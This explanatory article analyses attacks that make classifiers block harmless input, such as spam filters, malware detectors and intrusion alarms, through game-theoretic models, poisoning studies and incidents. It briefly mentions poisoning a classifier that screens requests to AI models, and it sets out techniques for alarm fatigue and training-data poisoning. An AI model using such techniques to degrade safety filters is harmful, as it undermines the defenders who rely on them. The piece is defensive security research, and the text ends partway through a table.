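# Attacks on Innocent Instances in Adversarial Classification: How Attackers Induce False Positives

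## Innocent instances and the attacker who alters them

Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers, such as spam filters and malware detectors, that receive some of their input from people who want them to make mistakes. In the familiar attack, someone disguises harmful input so that the classifier accepts it. In an attack on innocent instances, someone makes harmless input look harmful, or changes the detector so that it blocks harmless input. For example, a sender might fill ordinary newsletters with phrases common in spam. The filter then blocks the newsletters, and recipients who keep finding wanted mail in the junk folder eventually stop trusting the filter.

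Most people who write to a filtered inbox want to reach it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts how spammers soon learned to insert "non-spam" words into their messages and to break up suspicious words with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reports that known attacks by spammers on working filters tend to be disguises of this sort. Altering a legitimate message so that the filter blocks it takes effort and seems to waste the message, so it makes sense only for a sender who cares more about the damage than about delivery. One possible motive is to get the filter turned off, since a user whose filter hides many legitimate messages is likely to disable it and then see the spam as well.

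### Classes, errors and features

An instance is an item to be classified, such as an email, a program file or a network connection. Malicious instances (written "+") are harmful, and innocent instances (written "-") are harmless. The classifier receives only an instance's features, not its true class. Features are measurable properties of the instance, collected in a vector x = (x_1, ..., x_n). A simple spam filter has one feature per dictionary word, with the value 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 otherwise.

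A false positive is an innocent instance that the classifier labels malicious, and a false negative is a malicious instance that it labels innocent. An induced false positive is a false positive that an attacker has deliberately caused.

A learning classifier derives a rule from a training set of instances with known labels, then applies it to new instances, the test set. Many learning methods assume that both sets come from the same source and have the same statistical distribution. An attacker who controls part of either set can break that assumption.

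A message's true class depends on what it is, regardless of how it looks. Blocking a newsletter that somebody asked for is an error, even if the newsletter is stuffed with sales talk. But if the sender keeps adding sales talk, at some point nobody will want the newsletter, and the filter will be right to block it. Spammers face a similar limit, because a message that is disguised too heavily no longer sells the product.

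### The game of 2004

Dalvi and colleagues modeled adversarial classification as a game between Classifier and Adversary. Classifier learns a function C from the training set and gives each instance x the label C(x). Adversary may replace x with an altered version x' = A(x) before Classifier sees it. Changing feature i from x_i to x_i' costs W_i(x_i, x_i'), and leaving it unchanged costs nothing. The total cost, W(x, x'), is the sum over all features.

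Each player also has a utility, a number for how much the player values an outcome, written u(label given, true class). Classifier gains from correct labels and loses from errors, and may have to pay for measuring some features. (For email that cost is negligible. In counter-terrorism it can mean large staffs and expensive equipment.) Adversary gains when a malicious instance passes, so u_A(-, +) is positive, and loses when Classifier catches one, so u_A(+, +) is negative. Adversary chooses A to maximise

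U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))],

where the sum runs over all instances x and classes y, and P(x, y) is the probability of each combination. Classifier maximises the corresponding average of its own utility, less the measuring costs.

Ideally one would look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. That is generally intractable, so Dalvi and colleagues let the players move in turn, each knowing the other's parameters:

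1. Classifier trains as if nobody tampered with anything. It uses naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each feature as though the features were independent, and labels x malicious when the odds P(+|x)/P(-|x) exceed a threshold that depends on its utilities.
2. Adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings a malicious instance below the threshold. It makes them if they cost less than u_A(-, +) − u_A(+, +), the gain from getting the instance through.
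3. Classifier works out a new rule on the assumption that Adversary has done exactly this.

One of their tests used a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. At the mildest of three penalties for blocking good mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages without tampering. Once Adversary could add words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93. The ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages both before and after the attack.

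### Two assumptions that leave out the saboteur

The game's definition meant that the false positives could not have changed. Adversary cannot alter innocent instances (A(x) = x for each one), so legitimate mail reaches the filter as its sender wrote it. Adversary also has no preference about whether an innocent instance passes, because u_A(+, -) = u_A(-, -) = 0.

The limit on motive is the main reason Adversary leaves innocent instances alone. If Adversary could alter them but gained nothing by it, each alteration would still cost W(x, A(x)), so the best choice would be to leave them unchanged. Lifting the limit on ability therefore changes nothing by itself. Modeling a saboteur, meaning an attacker who profits when the classifier blocks innocent instances or loses its users' trust, requires both lifting that limit and making u_A(+, -) larger than u_A(-, -). It is then worthwhile to alter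 an innocent instance that would otherwise pass, so that it is blocked, whenever the alteration costs less than the difference between these two utilities.

The defence relies on both assumptions. Since Adversary alters only malicious instances, Classifier corrects only P(x'|+), the probability of seeing x' if the instance is malicious. It leaves P(x'|-) as estimated from the training set. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this can even reduce false positives, because a spammer would probably have disguised a message that looks like spam, which makes an undisguised one less suspect. But if somebody is also altering good mail to look like spam, P(x'|-) is wrong too, and the 2004 rule does not correct it.

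The omission matters more because Dalvi and colleagues regard false positives as the most harmful errors in spam filtering, yet the attacker in their model has no reason to cause them. They acknowledge the gap in their list of future work, which includes adversaries who produce innocent as well as malicious instances and who may "deliberately seek to make the classifier produce false positives".

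Several later models also assumed that the attacker leaves innocent instances alone. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) dropped the unrealistic assumption that each player knows the other's payoffs, but kept this restriction because it "is the case in most security scenarios". *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) gives nearly the same reason. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) has the same restriction but says it is important to extend the model to errors on legitimate instances.

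The claim that attackers rarely alter innocent instances fits what Huang and colleagues report about real spammers, but it seems less convincing as a reason to leave the case out altogether. Even a rare attack may well deserve a model if it causes the most serious kind of error, and researchers who assume it never happens are unlikely to find out how rare it is.

### Where these attacks fit in the taxonomy

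Computer security researchers made room for the saboteur early. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) refined it in *The security of machine learning*. It sorts attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack works through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the finished classifier at test time.
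- **Security violation.** An integrity attack aims at false negatives. An availability attack aims at false positives, which deny legitimate use.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one instance or a few, and an indiscriminate attack a broad class of them. This axis is really a spectrum.

The axes are independent, which gives eight classes of attack. Barreno and colleagues illustrate the first two axes with spam:

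| | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Training time** | Send harmless mail that shares its words with a planned spam campaign, so that the filter learns to pass them | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
| **Test time** | Disguise spam with altered headers or unusual synonyms | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies swamp the victim's inbox |

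The example of a test-time availability attack involves no induced false positive. The bounces and replies are not spam, and the filter may classify all of them correctly, but they do harm by making the good mail hard to find. Barreno and colleagues say such attacks on the learning component are uncommon. They suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service but can't influence training has easier ways to do it.

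The meaning of "availability" varies in this literature. In the 2006 version of the taxonomy, an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. The 2010 version narrowed the term to denial of service, "usually via false positives". Huang and colleagues use both wordings within a page. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes an indiscriminate availability attack as one that maximises classification errors and so denies service through false alarms.

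The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), is broader still. It defines an availability breakdown as any deliberate disruption of other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system. This includes attacks that exhaust computing time and energy without causing any wrong labels. It also includes poisoning, in which attackers place data in the training set to make the learned classifier err later, when the poisoning degrades the model's overall performance. NIST cites a spam filter that attackers trained to produce more false positives, but it also lists under availability breakdowns a poisoned detector for industrial plants that produces false negatives by missing real attacks.

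NIST classifies altering an instance at test time as evasion, and therefore as an integrity violation, regardless of which class the attacker wants the classifier to choose. Doctoring a harmless program to look like malware is thus an availability attack in the 2010 terminology but an integrity attack in the 2025 terminology. The 2010 terminology is the useful one for attacks on innocent instances, with "evasion" reserved for malicious instances that the classifier misses.

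### Three routes to an induced false positive

An attacker can alter the innocent instance, change the classifier, or tamper with what others report about the instance or its source.

An attacker can alter an innocent instance x so that the classifier blocks the altered version, A(x), although it would have passed x. Kozák and Jureček (2025) tried this on Windows programs in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*. Existing tools modify malware, in ways meant to keep it working, until a detector passes it. Kozák and Jureček reversed these tools to start from a harmless program and stop when the detector classifies it as malware. Where a tool inserts foreign content, their version inserts pieces of malware instead of pieces of harmless software. Some tools calculate which small changes would lower the detector's malware score fastest, and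 reversing that calculation only required flipping a sign.

They tested eight pairings of a tool with one of two machine-learning detectors. Depending on the pairing, the detector flagged between 16% and 98% of the altered harmless programs as malware. In three of the eight pairings, it was easier to get harmless programs misclassified than malware. The two highest rates came from tools that rewrite only the MS-DOS part at the start of the file, a leftover that Windows programs keep for compatibility.

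Test-time attacks on innocent instances may be rare because access is hard to get. The attacker has to get hold of somebody else's harmless program before the detector sees it, or else produce the harmless instance, as the newsletter sender does. Technical difficulty is probably not the reason, at least against detectors like these two.

**Changing the classifier.** The innocent instance stays the same, but a classifier that used to pass it now blocks it. The padded spam in the table works this way. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a version for malware detectors, whose developers often label their training files using antivirus engines or services such as VirusTotal that pool many engines. The attacker submits modified files to the labelling service and observes the labels it returns, without knowing anything about the detectors that will later train on the labelled files. One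 of the attack's two goals is "defamation", which means making the detector treat a chosen harmless program as malware, to the harm of its developer, vendor or users. The attacker tries to preserve the detector's overall accuracy so that nobody notices the attack during validation. A defender who watches only for general degradation, the mark of availability poisoning in NIST's sense, could easily miss it.

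Many systems judge an instance partly by where it comes from. Barreno and colleagues imagine an intrusion prevention system that blocks any machine from which intrusions originate. An attacker sends it intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate machine, and the system cuts that machine off. The attacker does not alter the victim's own traffic and need not tamper with the classifier's training. The classifier may even be right about every instance it examines, since the attacker's traffic really is an intrusion. The system errs by attributing that traffic to the legitimate machine, and a more accurate classifier would not correct this error. On online platforms, attackers can use complaints and reputation scores in the same way.

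## What an attacker gains when a harmless input is blocked

A spammer benefits directly when a filter passes spam, because recipients see the advertisement and a few buy. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues could therefore give Adversary a reward of 20 for each spam message that passed and 0 in every other case. A blocked innocent message brings the attacker nothing by itself. Any profit comes later, from what other people do or fail to do because of the block.

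| Aim | Who gains | When | Whose reaction decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a particular message disappear | A rival of the sender | While the message would still have mattered | The recipient, who must not go looking for it |
| Get the detector switched off or ignored | Anyone with malicious input to send | After enough false positives | Users, guards or analysts who lose patience |
| Keep the responders busy | An attacker with a real attack under way | During the flood of alarms | Operators who take the alarms seriously |
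| Cost the defender customers | A competing vendor | Weeks or months later | Customers, who must blame the product and pick the competitor |
| Get a third party punished | A rival or enemy of that party | As long as the block lasts | The defender, who enforces the label and hears the appeal |
| Provoke a bad change to the detector | Anyone whose malicious input fits the change | From the next update, possibly for years | Maintainers who retrain or adjust it |

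These aims differ in how much the user should notice. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) mentions a bidder who wants competing bids to vanish from a customer's inbox. This bidder needs the loss to go unnoticed, because a customer who realizes that bids are missing will search the junk folder. A spammer who wants the filter switched off needs the user to notice as many lost messages as possible. A daily list of blocked mail would therefore hinder the bidder and might well help the spammer.

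### The burglar's false alarm

Burglars have long used false alarms to get guards to ignore a detector. Ross Anderson describes the method in *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*. On a stormy night, a thief sets off an art gallery's alarm, leaves no evidence, and hides in the bushes. The guards come out and find nothing. Half an hour later the thief sets off the alarm again. This time the guards don't come out, and the thief breaks in.

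Anderson calls false alarms a denial-of-service attack on the people who respond to them, whether or not anyone caused them on purpose. Experience from electronic warfare suggests that radar operators do worse once more than about 15% of alarms are false, and most people who answer burglar alarms face a much higher rate. After three to five false alarms at a site in a year, many police forces stop sending a car there until a keyholder or the alarm company has checked the site. A thief who knows the local limit can set off that many false alarms before breaking in.

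A theft in Athens in January 2012 seems to have followed this pattern. Boettcher (2012) reported in *Picasso Works Stolen From Greece's Largest Art Museum* that someone set off the gallery's alarms many times on a Sunday and that guards then disabled at least one of them. Early on Monday, the thieves came in through a balcony door and took three works. According to the police account in Schneier on Security's *Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (2012), staff had investigated the earlier alarms and found no disturbance. After an arrest in 2021, DW reported that a man who had watched the guards for six months set off an alarm at one door to draw the guard away. The 2012 and 2021 accounts may both be true, but they describe different tricks, because guards disable an alarm when they have stopped trusting it and respond to one they still trust.

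*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models the trick that relies on operators believing the alerts, in the control rooms of industrial plants. An attacker who is already inside the network launches feints, attacks meant to set off alerts, and hides a real attack among them. In one example, the attacker keeps trying to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. Feints take few resources because they don't have to evade detection, but in the simulations the most destructive campaigns required more resources than the attacker could sustain.

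How much an attacker can increase distrust of a detector depends on how much analysts distrust it already. *Locks and Alarms* says trouble begins at 15% false alarms, but *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that intrusion detection systems often exceed 95%. Analysts may already ignore such a system. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the retailer Target's security staff missed genuine alerts before its data breach, but does not suggest that anyone deliberately wore them down.

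*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that directly targets a moderator's trust in a detector. A website uses one classifier to check posts, for example for hate speech, and a separate detector to flag posts that someone has altered to fool the classifier. A human moderator reviews the flagged posts. The attacker adds words that trigger the detector but leave the classifier's label correct, so the moderator sees a correct classification and an apparently pointless warning. Detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points on average, depending on the detector and dataset, while the classifiers stayed as accurate as before or became more accurate.

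The detector is arguably right in these cases, since somebody did tamper with the text, but the warning looks wrong to the moderator, which is what matters to the attacker. The attacker gains only if the moderator then stops trusting the detector and the company replaces or abandons it. The accuracy figures do not measure whether either of these happens.

### Rivals, customers and maintainers

The best-known accusation of sabotage for commercial gain concerns antivirus software. In August 2015 Reuters quoted two anonymous former employees of the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, who said it had tricked competitors' products into flagging clean files. They said it wanted to retaliate against smaller companies that copied its detections and to gain market share. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had been one of the victims of such an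 attack in 2012.

An antivirus company takes a risk if it tries to gain market share by inducing false positives in a rival's product. Customers who lose a file to a false positive may switch to the saboteur's product, but they may also conclude that antivirus software in general does more harm than good. Kaspersky Lab made a similar argument to Reuters when it said that no antivirus company would have done this, because of the effect on the whole industry.

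The chief operating officer of Avast, another antivirus company, suspected that the attacks came from malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". Krebs on Security (2015), citing interviews with the head of the Russian company Dr.Web, reported that both Dr.Web and Kaspersky Lab had experimented with ways to expose vendors who accepted rivals' verdicts blindly. Kaspersky Lab had done so openly in 2010, with harmless files made for the purpose. In such an experiment, the false positive is evidence that a vendor copied a verdict without checking it, and the experimenter gains by publishing it. Nobody has established who carried out the covert attacks, so the motive for them is also unknown.

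An attacker can gain a more lasting advantage if false alarms lead maintainers to weaken a detector. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer usually adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alarm. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Many exclusions name a file or its location, and a program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those by choosing a suitable filename.

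An attacker could therefore trigger a rule with harmless activity, wait for the exclusion, and later give malware the excluded name. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied exclusions in general and do not report anyone deliberately provoking one. Their figures suggest that such an attacker would have plenty of time to use the exclusion. An attacker could also use an existing exclusion instead of provoking a new one, since the rules are public and existing exclusions can be read.

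Retraining can also make a detector worse, though the measured effect is small. In one comparison, Kozák and Jureček replaced up to a tenth of a malware detector's training data with doctored files. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the retrained detector caught 83.9% of malware when the doctored files were harmless and 86.1% when they were malware.

### Whose message is it?

An attacker who alters their own legitimate message so that the filter blocks it loses the benefit of having it delivered. In the 2004 game with a saboteur added, the alteration is profitable when g − v > W, where g = u_A(+, -) is the expected gain from people's reactions to the block, v = u_A(-, -) is what the attacker would gain if the message arrived normally, and W is the cost of the alteration.

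When attackers get their own message blocked, v is positive. If a newsletter normally earns its sender 100, the attack is profitable only if the reactions to the newsletter's disappearance are worth more than 100 plus the cost of the alteration. When the filter blocks only that newsletter, g is close to zero and the sender loses money. The sender can profit only if the damage spreads, for instance because the filter starts to block other people's newsletters or because readers switch it off. Even then, the sender bears the whole cost, while every spammer benefits from the missing filter. This is probably one reason such attacks are rare.

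**A third party's message.** The attacker loses nothing when a stranger's message is blocked, so v is zero. If the third party is a rival, v is negative, because the message would have hurt the attacker. Examples include a competing bid and a competitor's program that customers might otherwise install. The attacker may then profit from the block even if nobody reacts to it.

Blocking the harmless data of the person who relies on the detector harms that person immediately, and the harm does not have to spread. But an attacker who can rewrite someone's mail or files can usually delete them too, which is simpler. Inducing a false positive is more useful to an attacker who can add material but not remove any, such as someone who can post a comment on the victim's website.

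Attackers can avoid the ownership problem by using instances that are worthless to them. Someone who writes a message only to mislead a filter's training loses nothing when the filter blocks it. Software makes this even easier, because an attacker can alter a copy and leave the original alone. Reuters describes a case from March 2013 in which someone inserted bad code into a copy of a legitimate printer file. Microsoft's antivirus program then quarantined the unaltered file on customers' computers because the two looked so similar, and the customers lost the use of their printer software.

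### What one error costs the defender

An attacker who simply wants to hurt the defender gains whatever the defender loses. In the 2004 experiments, Classifier received 1 for each correct label, −1 for each spam message it passed, and −10, −100 or −1000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message it blocked. The penalties for blocking are heavy because losing a legitimate message can be disastrous.

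If an attacker gets one spam message past a filter that would have caught it, the defender's utility falls from 1 to −1, a loss of 2. Getting a legitimate message blocked lowers it from 1 to −10 at the mildest penalty, a loss of 11. The last column below uses the experiment's 481 spam messages. If the filter passed all of them instead of catching them, the defender would lose 962 in utility.

| Utility of a blocked legitimate message | Loss per blocked message | Ratio to one passed spam message | Blocked messages that outweigh passing all 481 spam messages |
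|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 11 | 5.5 | 88 |
| −100 | 101 | 50.5 | 10 |
| −1000 | 1001 | 500.5 | 1 |

If each successful alteration takes the same effort, this attacker should prefer to alter innocent instances, because each one gains it between 5.5 and about 500 times as much as a malicious one. A spammer should not share this preference, because in the 2004 game the spammer earns 20 from a message that gets through and nothing from harm to the defender.

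Classifier also uses the ratio in the table as its threshold, so it labels a message malicious only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 to one. A defender who penalizes false positives more heavily therefore makes them harder to induce, but the protection grows slowly. In naive Bayes, adding a word that is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail multiplies the odds by roughly ten. Two such words are enough to make up the difference between the lowest threshold and the highest, while the damage per message rises 91-fold. The higher threshold also lets more spam through. Without tampering, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages at the lowest penalty and 165 at the highest.

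Kozák and Jureček's malware tests give some support to the assumption of equal costs. With the pairing of tool and detector least favourable to the saboteur, attacks succeeded on 16.3% of harmless programs and 36.3% of malware. If every attempt costs the same, a false positive therefore costs 2.2 times as much as an evasion. With the most favourable pairing, attacks succeeded more often on harmless programs (96.8%) than on malware (43.5%). A disadvantage of 2.2 would not cancel even the smallest ratio in the table, although these figures leave out the cost of getting the modified program scanned by someone's detector.

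The utilities themselves are harder to apply elsewhere because they describe email, where a miss does little harm. If a missed intrusion gave the defender −1000 and a false alarm −1, the ratio would reverse, and an attacker who wanted to cause damage would gain about 500 times as much from an evasion as from a false alarm. False alarms would then be worth causing mainly in large numbers.

### A small rate on a large number

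Even a small rise in a detector's false positive rate can produce many more false alarms, because most of what it examines is harmless. If it sees 1,000,000 innocent events a day, raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% increases the number of false alarms from 1,000 to 10,000. At five minutes each, the extra 9,000 alarms would take 750 hours to check every day, or about 94 eight-hour shifts.

Real attacks also become harder to find. If the same detector catches 100 real attacks a day, one alarm in 11 is genuine at the lower false-positive rate and one in 101 at the higher. The detector still catches as many attacks, but an analyst with time for 500 randomly chosen alarms would see about five of them instead of 45.

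An attacker who alters events one at a time must alter 9,000 a day to get this result. A single successful attack that changes the detector itself could produce just as many false positives, which makes this method attractive to attackers who want large numbers of them.

Whether 9,000 alarms would overwhelm a security team depends on the site. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from a research computing centre with a nine-member security team. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. From 2020 onwards, automatic blocking handled some of the rest. Another 9,000 alerts would fall well within the centre's normal day-to-day variation. The extra alerts might therefore achieve little there, but they might also arrive without anyone investigating their source.

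### Do attackers really leave innocent instances alone?

Naveiro and colleagues claim that attackers leave innocent instances alone in most security scenarios. They give no figures, but the analysis of motives supports the claim to some extent. Attackers benefit directly from evasion, while sabotage depends on how other people react, often benefits competitors who took no part in it, and may require access to someone else's data.

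The shortage of research on attacks that cause false positives is weaker support, since it partly reflects researchers' choice not to study them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing classifiers against attack, remarks that a harmless program misclassified as malware "may be uninteresting" to defenders. Kozák and Jureček noted in 2025 that work on doctored programs still dealt only with malware. That is changing. The first goal of *Rapid Poison* (2026), an attack on classifiers that screen requests to AI models, is to cause false positives on harmless requests.

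Reports from practitioners are hard to interpret. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", alarms explained by legitimate activity in the organisation. Yang and colleagues placed 49% of their alerts in this category. Most of these explanations are presumably correct, but an analyst would also close the case on a well-made induced false positive, because it would appear to have a legitimate explanation.

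In 2013, Microsoft nearly mistook an attack for a software fault. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) describes how the company's antivirus software wrongly flagged three legitimate programs, including a printer installer, on 7 March and affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours, but only a later investigation revealed that someone had poisoned its automated systems on 6 March.

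The investigation then found further attacks on Microsoft and other vendors. By October, Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, reported thousands of crafted files and suspect reports every month. The former chief technology officer of AVG, another vendor, told Reuters that waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for roughly four years. Batchelder told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because fixing the weakness mattered more. That was a sensible use of their time, but it left the question of motive open.

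Successful evasion can also go unrecorded, since a detector produces no alert for an attack it misses. But evasion often leaves other traces, such as stolen data or a damaged machine. At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, staff learned of four of the 11 successful attacks even though network alerts could not have revealed them. An induced false positive usually reveals the error but not the attacker, and once someone has restored the file or released the message, little is left to prompt a search for a cause.

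So Naveiro and colleagues may well be right about most scenarios, although the records needed to confirm this are poor and antivirus companies before 2013 were an exception. But even rare attacks can do considerable harm. Under the mildest of the 2004 penalties, induced false positives harm the defender as much as evasion does if attackers cause two of them for every 11 spam messages they get past the filter. Under the most severe penalty, the ratio is two for every 1,001.

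## How a defender models tampering with both classes

A defender who suspects that someone is altering legitimate mail usually doesn't know who it is, what they want, or how many messages they can reach, and can at best judge some alterations more likely than others. The 2004 game offers little help because it assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs, which lets Classifier work out exactly which messages Adversary will alter and how.

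### Treating the attacker's choice as random

Adversarial risk analysis is a systematic way to make such judgements. It advises one player, here the defender, and treats the other player's decision as random. To estimate the probability of each attacker action, the defender models the attacker's decision problem. The defender assumes that the attacker picks the action with the best expected result, but is unsure of the attacker's utilities and beliefs, and so gives each a probability distribution. Each draw from these distributions produces one possible attacker, whose best action the defender can calculate. After many draws, the defender uses the share of simulated attackers who choose an action as the probability of that action, and then chooses the response with the highest expected utility.

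Game theory handles private information by giving each player a hidden type. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) object that both players must start from the same probabilities for these types, which they find unrealistic in security because attackers try to conceal what they know and want. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the defender's own probabilities, but its answer is not necessarily an equilibrium, and inaccurate guesses about the attacker lead to bad advice.

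Attackers choose an alteration according to how likely they think the filter is to flag the result, so the defender has to guess what they believe about the filter. This is especially hard because their belief depends on what they think the defender expects of them, and so on without end. In practice, the defender stops after a level or two, when there is no more information to use, and assigns a vague probability distribution to the beliefs at that level.

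### ACRA step by step

Naveiro and colleagues applied this approach to classification and called the result ACRA. In their main example, the attacker may add at most one word to a spam message, and the filter works as follows:

1. It trains naive Bayes on clean mail. This gives the share of spam, p(+), the share of legitimate mail, p(-), and the probability of each message x within each class, p(x|+) and p(x|-).
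2. When a message x' arrives, it lists the originals from which an attacker could have made it. These are x' itself and every version of x' with one word removed.
3. For each original, it simulates the attacker many times. Each draw fixes the gain from getting spam through, the loss from having it caught, the cost of adding a word, the attacker's appetite for risk, and the attacker's belief about how likely the filter is to flag each version.
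4. It counts how often the simulated attacker turns x into x'. The share of such draws estimates p(x → x' | x, +), the probability that an attacker who starts with the malicious message x sends x' instead.
5. It multiplies this probability by p(x|+) and adds up the products over all originals. The sum replaces p(x'|+) in the usual comparison between the two classes.

Suppose a message contains "casino" and "invoice". If 70% of simulated spammers who start with "casino" alone would add "invoice", the defender's model transfers 70% of the probability of "casino"-only spam to this message. Ordinary naive Bayes would count "invoice" as evidence of innocence and might pass the message.

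In the experiments, the filter modelled an attacker who gains about 5 when a spam message passes, loses about 5 when the filter catches it, and loses between 0.4 and 0.6 for each word added. The attacker's belief about being caught came from a distribution centred on the filter's estimate. The distribution's width represents how unsure the defender is about the attacker.

Naveiro and colleagues used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each contained. They trained on three quarters of the emails, attacked the spam in the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. ACRA reached an accuracy of 0.919, with a false positive rate of 0.019 and a false negative rate of 0.177. In a test set of about 1,150 emails, it would block roughly 13 legitimate messages and miss roughly 80 spam messages. Ordinary naive Bayes reached an accuracy of 0.761 on the same tampered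 mail and missed half the spam. Ríos Insua and colleagues report that it reached only 0.886 even on untampered mail.

Naveiro and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the attacker could add two words. They used a faster approximation of ACRA on three collections of mail. Naive Bayes missed every spam message in two of the collections, while ACRA missed 5.7% in one and 30.5% in the other. ACRA also had a lower false positive rate than naive Bayes in all three, although in one it was barely lower (0.039 against 0.040).

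The attacker in the main test behaved much as ACRA predicted, since its payoffs were the averages of the distributions that the filter used. Naveiro and colleagues therefore also tested attackers whose beliefs about the filter differed from the assumed ones. Accuracy stayed above 0.87, and when the differences were large, ACRA performed better than a filter that treated the attacker's beliefs as known. But these tests varied only the attacker's beliefs, and the attacker always wanted spam to pass and had no interest in legitimate mail.

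### The rule for two classes

Like the 2004 filter, ACRA corrects only the spam side of the comparison and takes p(x'|-) from clean mail. In the discussion at the end of their paper, Naveiro and colleagues sketch how to correct the other side, but they do not test it. The defender treats innocent instances just as ACRA treats malicious ones, and replaces p(x'|-) with

Σ p(x → x' | x, -) · p(x|-),

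where the sum runs over all originals x that someone could have turned into x'. With u_C for the defender's utilities, the full rule is to flag x' if

[u_C(+, +) − u_C(-, +)] · p(+) · Σ p(x → x' | x, +) · p(x|+)

is greater than

[u_C(-, -) − u_C(+, -)] · p(-) · Σ p(x → x' | x, -) · p(x|-).

The first bracket is what the defender gains by flagging a malicious instance instead of passing it, and the second is what the defender loses by flagging an innocent one. If nobody alters innocent instances, the second sum reduces to p(x'|-) and the rule becomes the same as ACRA's.

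Sabotage raises the second sum for messages that a saboteur is likely to produce, so the filter needs stronger evidence before it flags them. It lowers the sum for messages that a saboteur is likely to alter. The probabilities of all innocent messages still add up to one, because sabotage only shifts probability from some messages to others.

To fill in the new sum, the defender has to simulate an attacker with the opposite aim. Let p_a be the probability, in the attacker's view, that the filter flags the message after alteration a, and let W be the cost of the alteration. Leaving aside the attitude to risk, a spammer's expected utility is

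u_A(-, +) − [u_A(-, +) − u_A(+, +)] · p_a − W,

which falls as p_a rises. For an innocent message it is

u_A(-, -) + [u_A(+, -) − u_A(-, -)] · p_a − W.

A saboteur values a blocked innocent message more than a delivered one, so the difference in the bracket is positive and the saboteur now aims for a high chance of being blocked. If that difference is 10 and adding a word lowers the saboteur's utility by 0.5, the word is worth adding when it raises the chance of a block by more than 5 percentage points.

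The defender can extend the formulas easily, but finding the numbers to put in them is harder. ACRA sets both of the attacker's utilities for innocent messages to zero, and a defender who models tampering with both classes has to estimate them instead. The signs of the utilities are obvious for spam, but for innocent mail even the sign of u_A(-, -) depends on whether the message is the saboteur's own or a rival's. The defender probably needs a separate distribution for each case.

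The feasible changes also differ, since a spammer adds words typical of good mail and a saboteur adds words typical of spam. A saboteur can alter only some of the legitimate mail. The sender of a newsletter can rewrite all of it, and someone who comments on a website can add text to the notifications the site sends, but neither can change a letter from the recipient's bank. A defender who assumes that a saboteur can alter every legitimate message will overestimate the innocent sum and let too much spam through.

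Finally, the defender can be certain that spammers exist but unsure whether there is a saboteur. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models a similar doubt about ordinary attackers. The defender faces an attacker with probability p and otherwise a harmless agent, who acts without regard to the classifier. A defender can likewise take a weighted average of the innocent sum with sabotage and p(x'|-) without it. The weight on the innocent sum is the probability the defender assigns to a saboteur being at work.

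### A filter with one suspicious word

A small example shows how much these quantities matter. Suppose 40% of mail is spam, and a filter looks for one suspicious word that occurs in 80% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. Out of 1,000 messages:

| | With the word | Without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 320 | 80 |
| Legitimate | 30 | 570 |

The defender's utility is 1 for a correct label, −1 for a spam message that passes and −10 for a blocked legitimate message. For messages with the word, the left side of the rule is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the right side is 11 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.33, so the filter flags them. For messages without the word, the figures are 0.16 and 6.27, so the filter passes them. The average utility per message is 0.51, compared with 0.20 without a filter.

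Suppose a saboteur inserts the word into a share s of the legitimate messages that lack it, and spammers don't change their mail. The right side for messages with the word becomes 0.33 + 6.27s.

| Share altered (s) | Right side, against 0.64 | Utility if the filter keeps flagging | Best reply | Utility of the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.51 | Flag | 0.51 |
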